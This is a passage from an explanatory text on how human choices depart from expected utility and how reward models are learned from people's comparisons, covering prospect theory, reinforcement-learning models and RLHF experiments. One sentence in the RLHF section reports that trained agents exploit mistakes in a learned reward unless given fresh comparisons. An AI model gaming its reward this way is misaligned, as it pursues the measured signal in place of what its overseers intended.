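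Later economists pointed out that people with transitive preferences could appear to reverse them in this experiment if they violated the independence axiom. To give participants a reason to state their true prices, the experimenters offered a random amount for the gamble and bought it if the offer exceeded the stated price. This turns each question into part of a larger gamble, so the stated price is the true price of the original gamble only if the person satisfies independence.

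In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a payment scheme that avoids this problem, and people still reversed their preferences. To find the cause, they also asked people to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of money. If Ann would take $4.00 for certain instead of the riskier gamble, her price of $5.00 was too high. If her choices between the gambles and the money formed a cycle, her preferences were intransitive. Of the reversals they could classify, only 10% came from intransitive choices, while 66% came from overpricing the riskier gamble. People apparently focus more on the size of the prize when they name an amount of money, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

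The result is a problem even if choices are always transitive. An analyst who fits utilities to Ann's choices will rank the safer gamble higher, while one who fits them to her prices will rank the riskier gamble higher. More data of either kind will make each analyst more confident without resolving the disagreement.

### The Allais choices and prospect theory

In the early 1950s, Maurice Allais devised two choices with prizes in millions of francs. Many people's answers, taken together, violate expected utility.

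| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. Setting the utility of nothing to 0, the first preference implies

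u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100).

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides gives 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500). But the second preference implies 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100). No utilities satisfy both inequalities, whatever the person's attitude to risk. The first choice differs from the second only by adding an 89% chance of 100 million to both options, and by the independence axiom, adding the same component to both options should not change which one the person prefers.

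Kahneman and Tversky tested a version with smaller, hypothetical amounts in 1979. In the first choice, 82% of 72 participants preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Sixty-one percent of the participants made this contradictory pair of choices.

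To explain such choices, Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory. It changes expected utility in two ways. A value function replaces the utility of wealth with the value of gains and losses, and a weighting function replaces probabilities with decision weights. In their 1992 version, the typical estimates were

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses;
- w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

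The factor of 2.25 makes losses count more than gains of the same size. With these estimates, someone would accept a coin toss that might lose them 100 only if they could win about 274 or more. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. For gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42, and a 99% chance 0.91.

The difference in weight between 99% and certainty explains the Allais choices. The best prize in a gamble gets the weight of its probability, and the next prize gets the weight added when its probability is included. A 33% chance has a weight of 0.334, and a 99% chance has a weight of 0.912. If the value of 2,400 is set at 1, the value of 2,500 is 1.037. In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334), or 0.92, which is less than the certain 1. In the second choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 0.346,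 slightly more than the 0.339 for a 34% chance of 2,400. Prospect theory therefore predicts the majority's answer in both choices.

The same estimates fail on Allais's original prizes, where they make the first gamble worth about 1.5 times as much as the certain 100 million. Kahneman and Tversky fitted the function to gambles over at most a few hundred dollars, so we shouldn't expect it to describe how people value fortunes.

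Noise could explain some violations of expected utility, but noise that depends only on the utility gap can't reverse a person's preference, only weaken it. In another problem from 1979, 80% of participants preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, to give a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, only 35% preferred the smaller prize. Expected utility requires the same preference in both cases, but it also makes the utility gap a quarter as large in the second, so errors should be more common. Under the Boltzmann rule, an 80% majority means a utility gap of 1.39, and a quarter of that gap predicts that 59% would choose the smaller prize in the second case, well above the observed 35%.

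Some economists have argued that other, less restricted kinds of noise could account for the whole effect. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested this argument on new experimental data, using a method that makes no assumption about how noise affects choices. They found a systematic preference, which noise could not explain, for both this pattern and the one in Allais's choices.

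### Ten thousand gambles

Kahneman and Tversky chose their problems to expose particular violations, so their results do not show how well expected utility predicts choices in general. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. The researchers paid participants according to one randomly selected choice.

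They compared classes of theories by training neural networks with different restrictions. To test expected utility, they let a network learn any function u that turned prizes into utilities, but required it to multiply each utility by its stated probability, add the results, and predict choices with the Boltzmann rule. To test prospect theory, they also let the network learn a weighting function. In further models they relaxed more restrictions, until the network could use all the information about both gambles in any way. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

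| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned value and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

Expected utility predicted choices well, and adding the weighting function improved its predictions by less than one percentage point. The learned weighting function exaggerated small probabilities less than in most applications of prospect theory, which Peterson and colleagues partly attribute to their broader range of problems. The largest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the alternative. This rules out any model that gives each gamble a fixed number and compares the numbers, however it calculates them.

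An unrestricted network is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues looked for a simpler model that predicted equally well. Their model, a mixture of theories, has two utility functions and two weighting functions. One utility function treats gains and losses symmetrically, while the other gives losses more weight. One weighting function leaves probabilities nearly as they are, as in expected utility, while the other exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much each function contributes. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble.

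The mixture keeps the basic arithmetic of expected utility, multiplying each transformed prize by its transformed probability and adding up the results, but it drops the assumption that a gamble has the same value in every comparison. The choice of utility function mattered most, and it depended mainly on the largest and smallest prizes and on how much the prizes varied.

Pooling people with different utility functions could make choices appear to depend on context, so Peterson and colleagues also fitted the models to individual participants. The mixture kept a modest advantage, with an average squared error in predicted probabilities of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory. They also got similar results with 1,000 new problems and new participants.

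Theories devised by people tended to beat the networks when there was as little data as in earlier experiments, and the networks overtook them only as the data grew. A simple utility function may therefore be the best choice for a small dataset even if it is wrong. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, found a similar advantage for networks in two-player games. Their network predicted over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

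### Centaur and prediction without a utility

A model can also predict choices without calculating a value for any option. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a large language model that they had trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. They rewrote the experiments as text, including tasks on gambling, memory and learning, and trained the model to predict what each participant did next. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants it had not seen in training better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices in some modified tasks, for example when the researchers changed the cover story.

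Centaur takes a description of the task and the participant's earlier answers, and gives a probability for each possible answer. This does not require the participant to be maximising anything, so Centaur can reproduce cycles, decoy effects and reversals wherever the data contain them. However, its output does not separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make. If people overprice risky gambles, an accurate prediction will include the overpricing.

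Critics dispute that accurate prediction makes Centaur a model of human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can repeat lists of digits far longer than any person can remember. Wei Liu and Nai Ding gave the model misleading instructions and found that its predictions still resembled people's answers to the original task, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns in its training data without understanding the task. These objections do not undermine its accuracy in predicting the choices of held-out participants in familiar kinds of experiment, but they are a reason to doubt its predictions for unfamiliar ones.

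### Failures that a richer utility function can absorb

A different kind of utility function can accommodate some of the failures. The Allais choices and the kinks in the Berkeley data are inconsistent with expected utility, but people who choose this way may still rank gambles completely and transitively. An analyst can then assign a utility to each whole gamble. This loses the main convenience of expected utility, which is that the values of a few prizes determine the value of every gamble made from them. A weighting function restores much of that convenience but adds one or two parameters.

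A better model of noise is enough to explain the red-bus/blue-bus example. If someone's ranking of the options changes from day to day, an analyst can use a probability distribution over several utility functions. This model can still predict how often the person will choose each option, but it no longer provides a single utility function that represents what the person wants.

Attraction effects, preference reversals and true cycles are more serious problems for a single utility function. If a decoy makes the $2.60 beer more popular, no fixed utility for that beer can explain the change, even with random noise. If Ann ranks two gambles one way when choosing and the other way when pricing, her utility function must depend on which question she is asked. In a true cycle, each option is preferred to one alternative but not to another, so its value must depend on which option it is compared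 with.

An analyst can always add the menu and the question to the inputs of the utility function, but without further restrictions the function can then fit any choices and so predicts none, like the reward for the spinning vacuum cleaner. Peterson and colleagues avoided this by allowing only two utility functions and two weighting functions and learning when to use each. Their model accurately predicted choices between new pairs of gambles. But it can give the same gamble different values in different pairs, so an analyst who wanted to know how good the gamble was for the person would still have to decide which value to use.

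## Experiments on how people learn from rewards

Cycles, decoys and preference reversals count against utility maximisation, but it might still be true that people learn from experience to choose whatever brings more reward. Psychologists test this weaker claim by letting people or animals choose repeatedly among options whose rewards they have to discover. The experimenter sets the rewards and so knows which choices would bring the most. But the options are usually meaningless symbols worth a few cents or drops of juice, so these experiments are better evidence of how people learn about rewards than of what they want in life.

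### A value for each option

The standard model of trial-and-error choice stores a value Q for each option, which is an estimate of the reward it brings. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r, the learner updates that option's value:

new Q = Q + α·(r − Q).

The difference r − Q is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects 50 points from pressing a key and gets 70. If α is 0.3, the expectation rises by 0.3 × 20, to 56. The latest reward from that key has a weight of 0.3 in the new expectation, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. The learner chooses by applying the Boltzmann rule with the Q-values as utilities.

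Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested this model on 862 people. Participants repeatedly pressed one of four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points, and the rewards drifted over time. In 4,085 of 4,134 blocks, participants scored higher than random choices would have, so their choices responded to reward. The best version of the standard model also allowed for forgetting and for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last key. It correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing.

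### Caring less or choosing more noisily

Some versions of the model multiply every reward by a reward sensitivity, ρ. Researchers would like to use it to find out, for example, whether people with depression care less about rewards. But if all values start at zero, multiplying the rewards by ρ also multiplies every Q-value by ρ, because

ρQ + α·(ρr − ρQ) = ρ·(Q + α·(r − Q)).

The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to exp(β·ρ·Q), so only the product of β and ρ affects behaviour. In the same way, doubling every chatbot score and halving β leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. If one group chooses the better option less often than another, we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the first group cares less about the reward or chooses more noisily.

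Researchers can separate β from reward sensitivity only by making further assumptions. If β is the same when a person chooses between amounts of money and between amounts of juice, for instance, the ratio of the two products of β and sensitivity gives the person's sensitivity to one reward relative to the other. Starting values other than zero also make β and sensitivity mathematically separable, but researchers can use this only if they know what the person expected before the first choice.

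### Matching

Animals can respond to reward without getting as much of it as they could. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein published an experiment with pigeons that could peck two keys, each of which made food available at irregular intervals. The pigeons divided their pecks in roughly the same proportions as the food they received:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where B is the number of pecks on each key and R is the number of rewards from it. This is the matching law. On Herrnstein's schedule, matching is close to the best policy. Once food becomes available it waits for the next peck, so the pigeon should check the poorer key now and then.

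On other schedules, matching earns fewer rewards than another strategy would. Suppose the left lever gives a reward on 20% of presses. At every step, whichever lever we press, the right lever has a 10% chance of loading a reward, which it holds until we next press it, and it can hold only one at a time. If we alternate between the levers, each press on the right has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance of giving a reward. Each lever then gets half the presses and gives about half the rewards, as the matching law requires, and 1,000 presses earn about 195 rewards. If we press the right lever only every eighth time, each press on it has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance of giving a reward, and 1,000 presses earn about 246.

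Someone who alternates has no obvious reason to change, since a press on either lever has about a 20% chance of a reward. They overlook that each press on the right lowers the chance of a reward on the next press there. Herrnstein explained matching by proposing that animals shift towards whichever option has the higher average return until the averages are equal, a process he called melioration. The standard model stores the same averages, so it would also settle near an even split. In 1979 Herrnstein and Gene Heyman tested pigeons on a schedule similar to the two-lever one. The pigeons came close to matching and earned fewer rewards than they could have.

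### Guessing in proportion

People also fall short of the maximum in a simpler task, in which they guess whether a light will appear on the left or the right. Suppose it appears at random, on the left 70% of the time. Many people guess left about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas someone who always guesses left is right 70% of the time.

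Despite the similar name, this behaviour violates Herrnstein's law. Left guesses make up only 70% of all guesses but produce 84% of the correct answers (0.49 of 0.58). Melioration cannot explain the behaviour either, because guessing left always has the higher average return.

A Boltzmann chooser with values of 0.7 and 0.3 produces the same choice frequencies as probability matching if β is about 2.1. But if the light appears on the left 90% of the time, the Boltzmann rule with the same β predicts 84% left guesses, while a person who matches would guess left 90% of the time. Testing people at several odds can therefore distinguish Boltzmann choice from probability matching.

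One defence of probability matching is that people are looking for a pattern. They may not believe the sequence is random, and someone who found a pattern could be right every time. In 2008 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler reported that people who matched probabilities were more likely to find a pattern when there was one. David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy found in 2002 that with financial incentives, useful feedback and long training, many participants came to choose the likelier outcome almost every time. Probability matching may therefore often be a stage in learning. An analyst who fits utilities to the early guesses would misinterpret the search for a pattern as a weak preference.

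### Values that depend on old alternatives

Practice does not remove every error, because people may be learning something other than how much each option pays. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) had 21 people choose between pairs of symbols that paid with fixed probabilities. In one pair, the symbols paid 60% and 10% of the time. In another, they paid 80% and 70% of the time. After each choice, participants saw what both symbols would have paid, and they learned to choose the better symbol in each pair. The experimenters then paired the 60% symbol with the 80% symbol without warning, and participants tended to choose the 60% symbol the first time they saw this pair.

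The explanation that Klein and colleagues propose is that people learn how much better a symbol is than its partner. Their relative model replaces the reward in the standard update with a difference:

new V = V + α·((reward of chosen option − reward of unchosen option) − V).

For someone who always chooses the better symbol, V approaches 0.5 in the 60/10 pair and 0.1 in the 80/70 pair. If these relative values carry over to the new pair, that person will choose the 60% symbol.

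A preference for the wrong symbol could also come from confusion at the sudden change, but confusion should not favour either symbol. In two earlier experiments with 54 people in total, Klein and colleagues offered a choice between two symbols that had both paid 80% of the time. Participants tended to choose the one previously paired with a 20% symbol over the one previously paired with a 60% symbol. They had no reliable preference between a 70% symbol and a 50% symbol, each of which had paid 20 percentage points more often than the symbol it was paired with. In the first experiment, the relative model gave participants' first choices in new pairs an average probability of 0.62, while a standard model gave them 0.43, worse than guessing.

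The same thing happens with amounts of money. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, gave 60 people pairs of symbols in which one had a 75% chance of the good outcome and the other 25%. The stake was €1 in some pairs and €0.10 in others, and in half of the pairs participants tried to avoid losing the stake rather than to win it. Afterwards, the researchers tested every combination of symbols without feedback. Participants chose the symbol with a 75% chance of winning €0.10 in 71% of its pairings and the one with a 25% chance of winning €1 in only 41%, although their average payoffs are 7.5 and 25 cents. They also preferred the €0.10 symbol when choosing directly between the two.

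The model that fitted best, according to Bavard and colleagues, mixes the actual reward with a relative reward. The relative reward is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse one, whatever the stake, so avoiding a loss of €1 counts as much as winning €0.10. If ω is the weight on the relative reward, the two symbols are worth

- 0.75·ω + 0.075·(1 − ω) for the 75% chance of €0.10;
- 0.25·ω + 0.25·(1 − ω) = 0.25 for the 25% chance of €1.

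The smaller prize is therefore favoured whenever ω is above about 0.26. Relative rewards help as long as the pairs stay the same. Noise may hide a 5-cent difference between two average payoffs, but rescaling makes it as noticeable as a 50-cent difference.

Unlike a decoy, which can change an option's value while it is on the menu, the old alternative here affects choices after it has gone. A utility function can still represent the final preferences if it gives the 60% symbol a higher utility than the 80% symbol. But that function would not measure the symbols' actual rewards, and someone who had learned about the same symbols in different pairs would need a different one. The effect may also be weaker outside these experiments, since people rarely see the outcome of an option they rejected. Klein and colleagues cite a study in which relative learning was weaker, but still present, when people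 saw only the outcome of their own choice.

### Repetition without value

People may also repeat a choice because they have made it before. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a model in which habits do not involve values. Each action has a habit strength, which moves towards 1 when the person takes that action and towards 0 when they take another, regardless of the outcome. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the strength starts at 0, taking the same road to work ten times raises it to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A separate process chooses actions for their consequences, and the two compete.

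Such a model can explain a classic finding about animal habits. After long training, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. An observer using the standard model would take the repeated pressing as evidence that the rat values the food highly.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found signs of a similar process in seven datasets with 594 people. In the main task, participants learned which of three keys was correct for each of two to six pictures. Each picture had two wrong keys, and Collins counted how often participants had already pressed each one. Someone who learns from errors should mostly avoid the wrong key they have tried more often. Participants did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in most of the datasets, and in two of them participants' late errors were more often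 ones they had already made several times.

A model that gradually lowers the value of wrong keys does not predict this. The best model combined two processes. Working memory learns immediately from right and wrong answers, but it holds little and forgets quickly. A slower process strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong. On its own, the slower process performs no better than chance. But working memory makes the person press the correct key more often, so the slower process strengthens mostly correct links. Their combined effect looks very much like that of one process that learns from reward.

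"Habit" may not refer to a single thing. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people's results on six habit tasks were almost uncorrelated. An analyst therefore can't measure someone's general tendency to form habits in one task and subtract its effect from their choices in another.

Conversely, rewards can affect behaviour that did not earn them. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* discusses experiments in which people credit a reward to features they know are irrelevant, mostly an option's position or how they responded. For example, someone who wins by choosing a red card on the left may then be drawn to the left, even after learning that only the colour matters.

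### Rewards created by a goal

All these models assume that the experimenter knows what counts as a reward. This is reasonable for points and money, but a goal can also turn an otherwise worthless outcome into a reward. In 2022, Samuel McDougle, Anne Collins and colleagues gave people a task in which unfamiliar images served as goals. Participants learned to choose the actions that led to these images, which produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine. The results also suggested that the prefrontal cortex, which helps maintain goals, influenced these signals.

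An observer who records only the images could not explain why someone pursues an image and then ignores it a moment later. If the description of the situation includes the current goal, a fixed reward function can represent the behaviour, much as remembering the direction taken in the first building solved the guard's problem. But the observer then has to know the goal before they can infer the reward.

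Goals might also explain relative values. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* tests a model in which people reward themselves for getting the best outcome available, in addition to the money. In one experiment, participants chose between the better option from a pair that could only lose money and the worse option from a pair that could only win it. They chose the second option, which had the higher average payoff, 40% of the time. The goal model and a model that rescales rewards both described the choices adequately. Bavard and colleagues' participants may therefore have valued the €0.10 symbol because it usually meant success, not because they misjudged the money.

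### What neural networks find in the choices

Researchers had to think of habits, relative rewards and goals before they could add them to a model. A newer approach is to train a neural network to predict choices and then examine the strategies it has learned. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) did this for monkeys, rats, mice and people in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. A recurrent network updates its internal state after every choice, as the standard model updates its Q-values, but it learns the update rule from data. For animals, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than every established model tested. For people, networks with 5 to 20 units gave the best predictions.

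Networks this small are simple enough to inspect. In one task, two monkeys chose between actions that were rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, and which action was better changed without warning. In the standard model, the value of an unrewarded action falls towards zero. In the network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded action moved towards the value of the other action. Suppose the chosen action has a value of 0.8 and the other has 0.3. After many unrewarded choices in a row, the standard model predicts a preference for the other action, while the network predicts near indifference. When Ji-An and colleagues added the network's rule to the standard model, the model predicted choices almost as well as the network.

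The networks sometimes improved only slightly on older models. They also need between 500 and 3,000 choices per animal, unless researchers pool data from many animals. With less data, the standard model can predict better.

Eckstein and colleagues used neural networks to find out which part of the standard model was at fault. They first replaced its formulas with networks that could learn any update rule, but kept a single value for each option and updated it using only that option's rewards. This model predicted 60.8% of choices, which was not significantly better than the standard model's 60.6%. A recurrent network with unrestricted memory predicted 68.3%. A better formula for the prediction error would therefore not have helped. The standard model falls short because its memory is limited to one number per option, which discards information about past rewards that people use.

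*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes programs that AI systems wrote to predict choices among four keys. Once simplified, the programs replaced the chosen key's value with its latest reward, instead of averaging that reward with earlier ones, and moved the other keys' values towards the average of recent rewards. A high reward on the last press therefore makes a person more likely to repeat it, but an earlier high reward makes them more likely to switch. This is because the latest reward has replaced the earlier one in the pressed key's value, but the earlier one still raises the values of the other keys. If this is right, people in this task respond to rewards without steadily building up a preference for the key that has given the most.

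### Whether the brain computes a common value

Brain recordings might show whether choices are based on an internal value. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from monkeys choosing between different quantities of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, the grape juice is worth three times as much per drop. The researchers compared such values with the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, some neurons responded to the value of one juice on offer, some to which juice the monkey chose, and some to the value of the chosen juice. A circuit for comparing values would need these inputs and outputs.

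Similar signals occur with other goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites a study in which activity in and around the human orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces. Electrical stimulation of this region also affects choices, and *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites this as evidence that the value signals there help cause them.

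Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that many neurons' activity correlates with value but doubt that it represents value on a common scale. Experimenters infer values from choices, so anything that influences choices, such as attention, will correlate with value too. The activity can also depend on the alternatives. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the monkey could also get a better one, and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret this as a sign that the comparison between rewards has already happened. They acknowledge that other studies found more stable responses.

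They propose instead that the brain learns directly which actions to take. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens successful actions may end up always taking the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This behaviour is optimal, but someone who read the strengths as utilities would wrongly conclude that the fourth action is worse than the third and that the first two are equally good.

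Klein and colleagues argue that relative value learning does not support this view, although it appears to. They reason that a learner that stores only what to do in each pair should have no preference in a new pair, whereas their participants did have preferences. Hayden and Niv assume that a tendency to favour an option can carry over to new pairs, and they cite another experiment on relative value as evidence that people learn actions directly. Klein and colleagues also fitted one model that learns actions directly, and it did not describe the choices in new pairs well. This result counts against that model, but other versions could still work.

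Experiments that disable the orbitofrontal cortex have produced conflicting results, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, which notes that several other regions also carry value signals. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switching off the part of the orbitofrontal cortex nearest the middle of the brain did not affect choices.

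Hayden and Niv propose a more direct test. A monkey first learns to associate some images with 0.1 ml of juice and others with 0.2 ml, then sees two of the 0.1 ml images together for the first time. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond to the pair as they do to a single 0.2 ml image. If they only identify the images, there is no reason to expect the responses to match. The test works even if the second 0.1 ml is worth less to the monkey than the first, because both offers contain the same amount of juice. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had tried it.

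## Experiments on learning rewards from people's comparisons

AI researchers can train a machine on a latent reward even if nothing in the brain corresponds to it. The reward only has to predict people's comparisons well enough for the machine to behave as intended. Researchers can check this with precision when they already know the intended reward, which is why many of these experiments use simple games. Experiments with such games are good evidence of how people turn a known reward into comparisons, but weak evidence that people have a reward function when nobody has given them one.

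### Training robots on short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. For each task, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of the predicted rewards in a clip as its utility. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward and produced new clips for people to compare.

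Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 700 comparisons for a robotics task took less than an hour. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Their feedback was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks. On some tasks, the agents did better than those trained on the real score, perhaps because people also rewarded progress that didn't raise the score. With about an hour of feedback, agents also learned behaviours that are hard to write a reward for, such as a backflip.

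Christiano and colleagues did not apply the Boltzmann rule in its pure form. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability was

0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05.

Under the adjusted rule, the predicted probability that a person chooses the clip with the higher reward never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward. If someone presses the wrong key when the gap is 10, the loss is 10 under the pure rule but only 3 under the adjusted rule. People could also say that they were unable to compare two clips. The researchers left those answers out of the data, so the fitted reward ranks even clips that people had declined to rank.

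The agents needed new comparisons throughout training because otherwise they could exploit mistakes in the learned reward. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first trained the agent to imitate an expert, then used comparisons to improve on the imitation.

The agents' success shows that summed reward is a good enough model for training, but not that people judge clips by adding up rewards.

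### Comparisons by people who know the rewards

Knox and colleagues tested that assumption by teaching people a reward function before asking them for comparisons. In their game, a van drives across a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50 and ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin adds $1, and a roadblock subtracts $1. Subjects recruited online read the instructions, drove the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. Knox and colleagues removed subjects who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 50 subjects and 1,812 comparisons.

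They then tested how well each preference model predicted the answers, given the true rewards. They fitted only the scale of the rewards, which plays the role of β. The average logistic loss on held-out comparisons was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave, so regret predicted better but neither model predicted well. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a comparison that someone answered with "same".

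The regret model did better because people cared about where a route started and ended. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, they still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed. They did so even though the researchers had designed the map to make the best route hard to find, which should have made regret harder to judge.

The researchers next tested whether a program could recover the rewards from the comparisons. They scored the resulting policies from 0, for random driving, to 1, for the best possible driving, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. Both preference models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 18 to 90. An inaccurate preference model can therefore be good enough if there is plenty of data.

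However, the summed-reward model needed help to do this well. Learning with this model cannot recover a constant added to every step's reward, and it failed badly in games that end on arrival until the researchers added a fix. They also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help this model, because without that batch its policies were worse than random driving.

The researchers taught the subjects the rewards, so the study tests only how people choose once they know the rewards. It cannot show that people have a reward function for vans, or for chatbot answers, before someone teaches them one. Excluding the subjects who preferred hitting a sheep also removed some of the people whose choices least fitted the rewards they had been taught.

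### Changing how people answer

If people do not follow the assumed preference model, researchers can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the delivery game. They showed some subjects each route's summed reward or regret, taught others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third set. Control groups saw the usual version.

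| Change | Target model | Subjects (changed / control) | Answers significantly closer to the model? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch games | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
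| Teach it, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | No | Yes |

The last column rests on how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving, without a significance test.

Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told subjects to use them. But a company can display them only if it already knows the reward, and then it doesn't need the comparisons. Teaching is more practical. Subjects who learned to calculate summed reward in the delivery game still used it in a visually different game with a spaceship and new rewards. Subjects who learned regret didn't carry it over to the new game, and they reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to change, since the control group's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well.

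The wording experiment replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small. The researchers then added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked some subjects in this version "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge a route by its rewards and by where the van ended up, even if that was due to luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Designers evidently cannot assume that people will interpret a question as intended.

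These results make a good fit harder to interpret. If people have been taught to add up rewards, their answers will fit the summed-reward model because they are following instructions, so the fit no longer shows how they would judge on their own. This does little harm in the delivery game, because everyone works from the same known rewards and the researchers can check whether the program recovers them. But a closer fit doesn't necessarily mean that the learned reward is more accurate. Teaching people to calculate summed reward made their answers fit the model better but made the program worse at recovering the rewards, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity that remains when people compare summed rewards.

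Nobody knows the true reward for chatbot answers, so a company could not tell whether a new instruction had clarified people's preferences or replaced them. Labellers may also have purposes of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they thought desirable. Such answers show what someone wants the machine to do, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

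A company can use this flexibility by asking more than one question. People asked to judge outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing, while people asked to judge decisions may say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Together the answers contain more information than either alone, provided the company records which question each person answered.

### Measuring how reliable people are

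Another approach leaves people's answers alone and estimates how noisy they are. But the comparisons determine only the product of β and the size of the rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, solved this by first giving people a known reward function. The program can then estimate β from the number of mistakes people make, and use that estimate when the rewards are unknown.

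In simulations, assuming too high a β did much more damage than assuming too low a β. Suppose a program is estimating whether option A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and starts with equal probability on each. A person who really prefers A compares them five times and, by chance, picks B three times. With β = 1, the program assigns 73% probability to the wrong conclusion. With β = 5, it assigns 99.3%. Too low a β would have left the program less certain, and a few more comparisons could still have corrected it.

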